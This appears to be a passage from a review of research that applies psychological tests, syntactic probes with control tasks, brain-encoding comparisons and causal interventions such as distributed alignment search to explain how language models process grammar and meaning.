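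The prediction also becomes harder to test as models improve. It concerns which tasks are harder for a model, and accuracy can't show this once the model gets everything right. The number of reasoning tokens may still differ between tasks. The effect should disappear if a model solves the task by writing and running a program, since a Python program's accuracy doesn't depend on how probable a sentence is. McCoy and colleagues saw GPT-4 do much better on their tasks with code, though they didn't test this systematically.

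### Predictions borrowed from human psychology

People find a green dot among red dots just as quickly however many red dots there are. Finding a green L among green Ts and red Ls takes longer as letters are added, because people have to check the letters one by one. When they have to answer too quickly to do this, they make many more mistakes. Psychologists attribute these mistakes to the "binding problem", the difficulty of keeping track of which colour goes with which shape when several objects share these features.

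In *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*, Ananthaswamy describes how Declan Campbell and colleagues gave both kinds of search to four models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extra distractors did not affect the models' accuracy when the target had a unique colour, but rapidly reduced it when only the target's combination of colour and shape was unique. Campbell and colleagues think this happens because the models process the whole image at once, like a person with no time to search.

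The theory predicts which scenes will cause these errors. Ku and colleagues report that when models had to describe several objects, they sometimes combined the colour of one with the shape of another, and did so more often in scenes where shared features could interfere. The theory also implies that a model should do better if it examines an image piece by piece. The experiments don't identify the parts of the network where the interference happens.

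Writing out the reasoning usually helps a model, but people do worse on some tasks when they think aloud. These include recognising faces, learning an artificial grammar from examples, and learning categories that have exceptions. Ryan Liu and colleagues gave versions of these tasks to language and vision-language models and found, as they had predicted from the human studies, that chain-of-thought prompting made performance worse. The reasons may not be the same, since describing a face could interfere with a person's visual memory in a way that has no counterpart in a model.

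### Judgements of probability and similarity

Probability theory gives researchers a standard that doesn't depend on what people do. For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A*) + P(not *A*) − 1 = 0

and

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events and combined its answers into sums that should equal zero under probability theory. The totals differed systematically from zero, much as people's do. When the researchers repeated a question, GPT-4's answers varied most if their average was near the middle of the scale and least if it was near either end, as people's answers do.

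The second similarity is partly arithmetic. If answers average 0.01 and none can be below zero, few can be far from the average. The first similarity is a real inconsistency, but calling it human-like doesn't explain it, and later models may not show it. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) presents a family of models built to give probabilities for decisions, and reports that the larger ones answered related questions more consistently. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that larger models generally handled simple probability distributions well, although superficial changes to the possible outcomes affected their answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* found differences between people's judgements and those of recent models.

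Language models, like people, are also more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. The analysis in *Embers of Autoregression* offers a possible explanation for the models' bias, since a believable conclusion is usually more probable text. This explanation would need its own test, for example with conclusions that are true but rarely written down.

Similarity judgements have produced more surprising results. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli in six domains: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. They then used multidimensional scaling, which turns ratings into a map. In its simplest form, it gives each item *i* a position *x*<sub>i</sub> so as to minimise

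Σ (*d*<sub>ij</sub> − |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>|)², summed over all pairs,

where *d*<sub>ij</sub> is how different the model judged items *i* and *j* to be. Distances on the map then match the judgements as closely as possible.

GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours produced the colour wheel. For musical notes, similarity ratings fell as the interval between the notes grew but rose again at an octave. A helix can represent both patterns, unlike a straight line, because each turn is an octave and every note lies directly above its counterpart an octave lower. People's ratings and GPT-3's both produced this shape.

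These models had learned mostly from text, so the experiment shows that text carries a lot of information about how things look and sound. It doesn't show that a model uses a colour wheel when it writes about colours. A model could also have learned about colour wheels and octaves from textbooks. Psychologists can infer people's mental representations from ratings partly because the results are stable. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science*, cite a study by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues in which the structure of people's concepts stayed much the same across tasks, languages and cultures, while the structure recovered from LLMs varied considerably with the task. A map from one set of ratings may therefore describe a model's behaviour on that task and little else. The method is controversial even for people. Amos Tversky argued that human similarity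 judgements break the rules that any distance must obey, such as being the same in both directions.

### Word associations

Companies train chatbots to avoid expressing prejudice, so asking a model about its views on women may reveal only that training. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who want to seem fair, so the Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair the names of social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words instead of asking for their opinions.

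Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the test for models. They gave a model words such as "home", "office", "parent", "management", "salary" and "wedding" and had it choose "Julia" or "Ben" for each. GPT-4 often matched Julia with home, parent and wedding, and Ben with office, management and salary. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether women were bad at management, it advised against stereotyping. Ku and colleagues add that the associations affected the model's later decisions, which makes the test useful for finding problems that direct questions miss.

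It adds less as an explanation. Distributional semantics already predicts that a model trained on ordinary text will associate women's names with weddings, because the people who wrote the text made that association. Ku and colleagues describe the associations as closer to the model's true representations, which safety training teaches it to conceal. But the evidence shows only that two kinds of prompt produce different behaviour. The model may not have a single underlying attitude that appears under one kind of prompt and is hidden under the other.

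### Threats to validity

Many classic psychological tests are in books and on websites, along with their answers, so a model may have been trained on them, which makes a correct answer hard to interpret. *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* (Yax and Palminteri, 2026) proposes a Bayesian framework for drawing conclusions from the behaviour of any kind of system. In Bayesian terms, a result supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Solving a puzzle is good evidence of reasoning in a person who has never seen it, but much weaker evidence in a model, because a model that had only memorised the answer would also succeed.

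The usual remedy is to write new test items. McCoy and colleagues asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In one version, they used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of web text. They still couldn't rule out memorisation, because they had no access to GPT-4's training data.

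The same experiment showed how much a prompt's wording matters. GPT-4 did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, but also when it began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information about the task. In another test, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits and 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals. A score from a single prompt is therefore a poor measure of an ability. Researchers can vary the wording and report the range of results. They can also make only comparative claims, as McCoy and colleagues did, such as that one task is harder than another under the same prompt.

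Asking one model a thousand questions is more like a long session with one participant than an experiment on a thousand people. Andrew Nam of Princeton suggests training, say, 30 copies of a model from different random starting points and reporting how much their scores vary. This is practical for small models but would be extremely expensive for the largest ones.

Comparisons between models and people can be unfair because human participants usually get instructions, and often practice, while a model may get a bare question. Niu and colleagues cite work by Andrew Lampinen in which models given a little prompting outperformed people on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Researchers who tested the models without prompting could have concluded that the models lacked this ability. Giving both groups the same instructions and examples removes the most obvious unfairness.

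The same instructions may set different tasks for a person and a model. Yax and Palminteri borrow the term "umwelt" from biology, where it means the world as an animal's senses present it, to describe how a model perceives and interacts with the world. They argue that researchers should consider a model's umwelt when choosing tasks and when deciding beforehand which explanations are plausible. In one task, for example, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter in a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard, which is easy for anyone who can see a keyboard. GPT-4 never got a whole sentence right. Its score rose to 1% when they showed it the rows of keys as text, and to 12% when they listed the replacement for every letter. The last version did not require knowing the keyboard layout, so GPT-4 must have had other difficulties as well.

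Asking the model how hard a question is doesn't solve the problem. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had answered wrongly, across three kinds of task, it gave every one a 1 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard).

Tests designed for people can also make models look more human than they are. An accurate model will resemble an accurate person because there is often only one way to be right, and a test built around human mistakes may miss the mistakes that only models make. McCoy and colleagues recommend first working out a model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it learned to solve, and only then asking which of them people share. They did the first part but did not test people on their tasks. They suspect that people would also read "owl" as "own", since people often correct an implausible sentence without noticing, but they doubt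 that people who could decode text shifted by three letters would be almost unable to decode text shifted by two.

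## Correlational evidence from probes and brain recordings

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations as well as its behaviour. The activations are thousands of numbers for every token and are hard to interpret on their own, so researchers relate them to something better understood, such as a linguist's description of the sentence or the brain activity of a person reading or hearing it. In both cases, they fit a formula that predicts one set of data from the other, then test it on new text.

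### Reading syntax trees from activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations. The best-known syntactic probe dates from 2019, when John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for whole syntax trees inside the language models of the day. In a dependency tree, every word except the topmost one hangs from the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Keys to cabinets rust", "keys" hangs from the verb "rust", "to" hangs from "keys", and "cabinets" hangs from "to":

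| Pair | Distance in the sentence | Distance in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| keys, to | 1 | 1 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 1 |
| cabinets, rust | 1 | 3 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 2 |
| to, rust | 2 | 2 |
| keys, rust | 3 | 1 |

"Cabinets" is next to the verb but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is three words from the verb but only one link away in the tree. A model whose activations encode these tree distances would have the information it needs to avoid matching the verb to the nearest noun.

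The probe is a single matrix *B*. If *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> are the model's vectors for two words, the predicted distance between them is

*d*(*i*,*j*) = ‖*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖²,

the squared length of the difference after *B* has transformed it. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes the training. For each sentence with a known tree, a program adjusts *B* to reduce the gap between the predicted distances and the true ones. The same *B* has to work for every sentence.

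In the example, *B* would succeed perfectly if it moved the words to these points in three dimensions:

keys (0, 0, 0), rust (1, 0, 0), to (0, 1, 0), cabinets (0, 1, 1).

The squared distance from "cabinets" to "rust" is then 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, and from "keys" to "rust" it is 1. The squared distances for the other four pairs also match the number of links between the words in the tree. Squaring helps because each link can be perpendicular to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths add up along a path. To draw the tree, a program joins all the words with the shortest links it can, here keys–rust, keys–to and to–cabinets.

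According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), the method worked particularly well on the language models ELMo and BERT, compared with baselines that used only information about individual words.

Later probes refined Hewitt and Manning's. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a "perceptron probe" that is trained only to produce the right tree, not to get every distance right. Hewitt and Manning's probe doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or whether the link marks a subject or an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this with a probe that uses directions as well as distances.

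These results don't establish what the probes detect, because words that are close in a syntax tree are often also close in the sentence, so a probe can get many links right without detecting syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) described it as still unclear whether such probes find abstract structure or rely on heuristics and statistical cues.

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy would reveal little about the model. If the activations preserve which words are in the sentence, a large enough probe with enough examples could learn to parse from scratch. Researchers therefore usually keep probes small.

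Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tag 17. The language model ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

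| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on the meaningless task, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

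Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model stores something. Linear probes read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. This could mislead anyone who ranks layers by accuracy alone, for instance to argue that a model handles parts of speech before syntax.

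Other researchers accepted the need for a control but disliked this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of a linguistic task because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but has only one tag in the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels need a long message even if a probe eventually gets them right, so this measure doesn't depend on choosing a probe of the right size.

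Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as a check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a chain of thought into the model will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

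Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the rest of the network may not use. The vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" probably encodes that the word starts with "c", which has no bearing on the choice between "are" and "is". Similarly, a probe might detect that "keys" is plural from activations that have no influence on the verb. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's choice of verb changes.

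### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists have their own version of the probe, which they call an encoding model. It predicts brain activity from some description of what a person is reading or hearing, and for about a decade researchers have taken that description from language models. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, follow the standard procedure:

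1. People read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity. With functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, the result is a response *y* for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and record its activations *x*.
3. For each voxel, they find the weights *w* that minimise Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + λ‖*w*‖², where the sum runs over the pieces of text. The second term penalises large weights, which would otherwise let the formula fit noise.
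4. They use these weights to predict responses to text that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
5. They divide the correlation by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of how well one person's responses can be predicted from other people's.

If the correlation were 0.3 and the ceiling 0.4, for example, the normalised score would be 0.75.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the strongest transformers explain close to 100% of the variance that any model could explain in fMRI data and in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. According to AlphaGalileo's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found that a model's context-dependent vectors predicted brain activity better than the phonemes and morphemes of classical linguistics. In *Neural Correlates of Language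 Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) tested whether correlations between models and brain activity arise only because models have so many activations to choose from, and found that the correlations remained after the number of dimensions was reduced.

These scores depend heavily on which text the researchers hold out. One widely used dataset consists of short passages on 24 topics. If researchers hold out random sentences, they have usually fitted the formula to other sentences from the same passage. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the raw scores of trained models halved. They conclude that models still have room to improve on these tests, which is hard to reconcile with a figure near 100%.

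In one study, untrained models with random weights still scored about half as high as trained ones at predicting brain recordings. Much of this came from the architecture, since any network that mixed information from several words did better than one that used only the last word. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything in particular about language.

Training improves a model's score for predicting brain recordings, but only early on. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight sizes of the Pythia model at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. The scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell. Because the scores followed the models' results on grammar tests more closely than their results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the researchers infer that the brain's language network mainly encodes the form of language.

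*Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor* reports contrary evidence. It altered the sentences given to the models and found that the fit with fMRI responses depended mostly on words with meaningful content, and much less on word order or function words such as "the". The two results may be compatible. A model presumably learns what common words mean during the same few billion tokens in which it learns grammar, so a correlation over training can't separate their effects.

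### Whether models and brains share principles

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for taking these results seriously. They argue that LLMs succeed because the models represent every aspect of language, from word endings to meaning, as patterns of activity spread over many units in a single space, and because they learn from the statistics of language in context without ever having to find rules. They also argue that the brain works in the same way, and that refining theories built on symbols and rules will not explain how either system produces language.

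Nastase and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might learn rules by statistical means. English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet were missing," matching the verb to "keys," which looks like a rule. Nastase and colleagues prefer to call it a convention, a regularity that people learn from experience, and they deny that a sharp line separates such regular patterns from irregular ones. "Make" goes with almost any adjective ("He made her sad"), while "drive" goes only with adjectives that describe losing one's composure ("He drove her crazy"). A model learns both patterns in the same way, from examples.

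A good fit between an encoding model and brain recordings shows that the language model and the brain both capture certain features of the text. Some researchers accept that it doesn't show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm. They defend the narrower claim that both systems have arrived at the same format for representing language.

Murphy replied in September 2026 that alignment between models and brains does not identify a mechanism. Three other works from 2026 support this objection. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* notes that encoding models test whether a language model's features predict brain activity, not whether the brain uses the same algorithm. *Linguistics and Human Brain* suggests that models and brains may look alike because both are sensitive to the statistics of language. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* applied a series of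 controls to prediction results like those in published studies, and none of the results passed every control.

Nastase and colleagues concede the point about algorithms, so the remaining dispute is about how much a shared format matters. It seems to matter rather little for explaining a language model. They describe codes of this kind as nearly ubiquitous in neuroscience, so a system can have one without doing anything like language. A network can also follow rule-like procedures in this format. McCoy's network for syllables used continuous vectors and still acquired the biases of a generative theory.

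*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads with recordings of people's eye movements and brain waves, and reports that the human-like heads are "not the ones that compute". If this holds generally, researchers who use human data to decide where to look in a model will tend to look in the wrong place.

### Who did what to whom

Ordinary stories make it hard to test whether a model represents sentence structure as the brain does, because sentences that differ in structure nearly always differ in their words too. To separate structure from wording, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote six sets of sentences, 108 in total, with mostly the same words within each set. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman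 to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful fMRI scanner.

Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of an encoding model. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the brain's two responses were, and how similar the two sentences were according to a model. They then correlated the two sets of similarity scores. This method needs no fitting, and it works for models that represent a sentence as a graph as well as for those that use vectors.

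Across all 5,778 pairs, simply averaging the vectors of a sentence's words did about as well as a transformer. The 918 pairs from within the same set gave a different picture. These are the correlations in the language network:

| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
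| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 |
| Hybrid, with a separate vector for each role | 0.070 |

The negative figures arise because swapping the director and the cameraman changed the brain's response considerably but barely changed the average of the word vectors. The transformers' vectors were also less sensitive to the swap than the brain was.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence meaning in the way the brain does. They stress that transformers may still represent who did what to whom, and their results support this. The hybrid model relied on GPT-4 to label the role of each word. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 918 sentence pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with those from 502 people, higher than for any other method. GPT-4 must have had the information somewhere, even if the vectors that researchers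 usually extract from transformers don't reflect it well.

People's ratings of meaning for the 918 pairs had almost no correlation with the brain responses, which makes the brain data harder to interpret. A model's failure to match the scans therefore doesn't prove that it gets the meaning wrong. A reviewer of *When word order matters*, the first version of the study, noted that a model could also match the brain for reasons unrelated to syntax, such as sentence length. Fodor and colleagues controlled for length and visual similarity, and the hybrid model still came out ahead. But all the correlations are small, and they concern the similarity of whole sentences rather than how a model picks its next word.

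### Disabling language-selective units

Researchers can alter a model in almost any way, which they can't do to a volunteer's brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that neuroscientists should take advantage of this by treating models as organisms to perturb. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, altered brain alignment itself. They found that models trained to predict brain activity badly did substantially worse on language tasks than closely matched models that predicted it well. Whatever helps a model predict brain activity therefore seems to help it handle language too. This may simply be word meaning, which any system that handles language would need.

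To locate a person's language network, neuroscientists compare the brain's responses to sentences with its responses to lists of non-words, and keep the places that respond more to sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues apply this method, called a localiser, to a model's units and typically keep the 128 most selective.

"Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?" reports that the localiser found language-selective units when applied to 18 models. This alone is another correlation, since a unit may respond to sentences without affecting the output. In "The LLM Language Network" (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and two colleagues therefore disabled the units, and the models got worse at language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

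In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by estimated effect instead of by selectivity. They wrote pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "the key" (is) and "the keys" (are). For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that activation would shift the model's preference between the answers. They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

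They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other prompt and tested the model on all the other tasks:

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a brain score, because the researchers changed the neurons and measured the effect. The results in the right-hand column show that the change didn't simply damage the whole model. Without their language neurons, the models made errors of syntax and word form but mostly still reasoned correctly. This supports Mahowald and colleagues' suggestion that models might need separate mechanisms for the form of language and for its use.

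Han and colleagues interpret the result as brains and models converging on the same organisation. The four domains came from neuroscience, but much the same four groups emerged when the researchers sorted the tasks only by which of the models' neurons they shared. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary within each domain is unlikely to explain the finer groups.

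Tasks of the same type shared the most neurons. Different forms of syntactic problem, for example, drew on the same neurons. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The overlap among syntactic problems gives some support to the idea that a single mechanism handles subjects, questions and relative clauses, but two tasks can share neurons and use them differently.

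## Causal tests of grammatical hypotheses inside models

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as probe them. This is the most direct test of whether linguistic theory helps explain the model's internals, because researchers have to use a hypothesis about grammar to predict how the altered model will behave.

Researchers needed a distinction from linguistics to construct the sentences for each experiment below, as Futrell and Mahowald would expect. The interventions test whether the model makes the same distinction.

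### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention needs two sentences, a base and a source. Take "The key to the cabinet" as the base and "The keys to the cabinet" as the source. The hypothesis is that the model stores the number of the subject and uses it to choose the verb. The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the source and save its activations.
2. They run it on the base, but at one place in the network they replace some of the activations with the saved ones.
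3. They let the model finish its computation and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from an unaltered run on the base.

If the copied activations carry the subject's number and the model uses it, "are" should become more probable, even though the text still contains "key". If the model doesn't use these activations to choose the verb, the probabilities should stay roughly the same.

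In the simplest version, activation patching, researchers copy the whole output of one component, such as an attention head. This works well if the two sentences differ only in number. If the source were "The authors near the senator", the copy would also carry information about authors, and it would be hard to tell what had changed the verb.

### Learning which direction to change

To copy the number and nothing else, researchers have to know how the network encodes it. The information may be spread over many of the thousands of numbers in a vector, so they look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of those numbers. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a way of learning the direction, distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). In its one-dimensional form, the altered vector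 is

*h*′ = *h*<sub>base</sub> + (*a*·*h*<sub>source</sub> − *a*·*h*<sub>base</sub>)*a*,

where *a* is a vector of length one that points in the chosen direction. The product *a*·*h* measures how far *h* extends in that direction.

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers each, and that *a* = (0.6, 0.8). Let the vector for the base, "The key to the cabinet", be (0.2, −1.4), and the vector for the source, "The authors near the senator", be (−1.2, 3.4). Then

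*a*·*h*<sub>base</sub> = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−1.4) = −1,

*a*·*h*<sub>source</sub> = 0.6 × (−1.2) + 0.8 × 3.4 = 2,

*h*′ = (0.2, −1.4) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1).

The new vector has a component of 2 along *a*, like the source, and a component of 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), like the base. The source's component along that perpendicular direction is −3. If *a* encodes number and the perpendicular direction encodes whether the subject is a person, the new vector represents several keys, which neither sentence mentions, and the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

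A program finds *a* by starting from a random direction and adjusting it over many pairs of sentences to make the source's verb more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the direction on new pairs, usually with a log odds-ratio:

log [ P(is)/P(are) before × P(are)/P(is) after ].

If the probabilities of "is" and "are" were 0.16 and 0.01 before the intervention and 0.02 and 0.08 after it, the score would be log(16 × 4), or about 4.2. A score of zero means the intervention had no effect.

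A direction can pass this test even if it is made up of simpler representations than the hypothesis assumes. In one of their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found what looked like a perfect representation of whether one word entails another, but when they examined it more closely, they could break it down into representations of which words were present.

### Twenty-nine grammatical tasks

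*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights on 29 grammatical tasks, nearly all adapted from an earlier collection of behavioural tests. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which should lead to "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should lead to "are". The second noun is plural in both, so only the number of the subject can explain the difference in the verb.

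They compared DAS with other ways of choosing a direction, including the weights of a linear probe. They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. In a task where the model should continue with "he" or "she", for example, the control replaced these words with the meaningless labels "dog" and "give". These are the average scores for the largest model:

| Source of the direction | Effect (log odds-ratio) | Effect after subtracting the control |
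|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Subtracting the control can raise a score if the direction pushes "dog" and "give" slightly the wrong way.)

DAS had by far the largest effect, but most of it disappeared after the correction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had seen the same problem in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), where a version of DAS had substantial effects even in a network with random weights. Probes find directions only by reading activations, but intervening on those directions also changed the model's behaviour, so the model uses at least some of the information that probes detect.

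The agreement results support a distinction that all schools of linguistics share. Interventions on other tasks also showed how a model moves information between words, which the grammatical rule doesn't specify. For example, English allows "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but not if the sentence begins with "The athlete". In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the prediction of "any" depended on "no", as the rule implies. The information about "no" moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, where the model used it to predict "any".

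### Whether different constructions share a mechanism

Linguists group together several constructions that look quite different. In "I know who the man liked", "It was the boy that the man liked" and "Actually, the boy the man liked", a phrase near the beginning fills a gap after "liked".

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions, mainly in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. One pair of word sequences was "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him", and "I know who the man liked", which can end there. They trained DAS on six constructions and applied the resulting direction to the seventh. If the model handled each construction separately, the direction should have had little effect on the seventh.

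The directions transferred to the held-out construction. At every position in the single-clause sentences, they had a significantly larger effect on it than on either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs with and without objects, so it had the same possible next words as the real task. This second control was needed because a direction that only made a full stop more likely would have passed the main test.

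The transfer also depended on things that the usual account of filler-gap constructions leaves out:

- It was stronger when both constructions involved a person ("who") or both involved a thing ("what").
- Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on others. Common ones were slightly better sources, although relative clauses, the most common of the seven, were a poor source.
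- Directions from one-clause sentences transferred weakly to sentences with a second clause. Their effect fell at the first verb and recovered only towards the second.

The experiment therefore supports the linguists' grouping, but the mechanism is less uniform than a single abstract rule. Generative linguists can cite the transfer as evidence for their view, and usage-based linguists can cite the effects of words and frequency, although the evidence about frequency is weak because the experiment covered only seven constructions.

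Two constructions could also produce similar vectors through different attention heads, and this method would not detect the difference. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual heads while the model processed the same seven constructions. They used a wider vocabulary and several possible next words, so that a head responding only to "who" or predicting only "him" would not be mistaken for a general mechanism.

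In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads mattered for all seven constructions, especially two in one middle layer and a third two layers later. These heads carried information from the filler to the last verb, and later layers used it to predict the next word. Sentences about capital cities, which linked words a similar distance apart, showed a different pattern. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a mechanism shared across constructions, which appeared earlier in training for common constructions than for rare ones.

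Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. Strengthening the heads improved the scores on filler-gap sentences or left them unchanged. It also improved other scores, including those for subject-verb agreement, but only where another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The heads may therefore help with hierarchical structure in general. If so, linguists were right to expect shared machinery for fillers and gaps, but the same machinery also handles other constructions.

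The same study found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever". These words can appear in negative sentences, questions, conditionals and several other contexts. According to a well-known theory from 1979, these contexts share a logical property called downward entailment, meaning that a statement about a general category implies the same statement about a narrower one. For example, "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Linguists later objected that some of the contexts, such as questions, lack this property.

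The important heads and layers varied across eight contexts. This variation counts against the idea that these models detect a single logical property and use it in every context. It better fits the later linguists' more varied account, though it doesn't show that the models divide the contexts as those linguists do.

### Islands that are only partly closed

A filler usually can't be linked to a gap inside only one of two phrases joined by "and". For example, "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. The linguist John Ross proposed a general ban on such links in 1967, but people typically accept "I know what she looked down and saw". Abigail Fergus and colleagues collected ratings of 46 phrases of this kind from 442 people and found that acceptability varied by degrees.

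*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) adapted 33 of the phrases and measured how strongly 25 models linked "what" to a gap in each, using the same combination of four surprisals as earlier filler-gap tests. The correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across models.

They then looked inside three small models, including GPT-2. They used DAS to learn a direction from ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got", and applied it to sentences with two verbs. The direction had a larger effect on the phrases where the model predicted a gap more strongly. This suggests that the models use their normal filler-gap mechanism in all these sentences and that something weakens it in the bad ones.

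To find out what, they trained a second set of directions to make the model treat unacceptable phrases as if they were acceptable. They used only 16 phrases and held some back for testing. The positions of all 33 phrases along these directions correlated strongly with how much the model expected a gap, so the directions captured the intermediate cases as well as the extremes.

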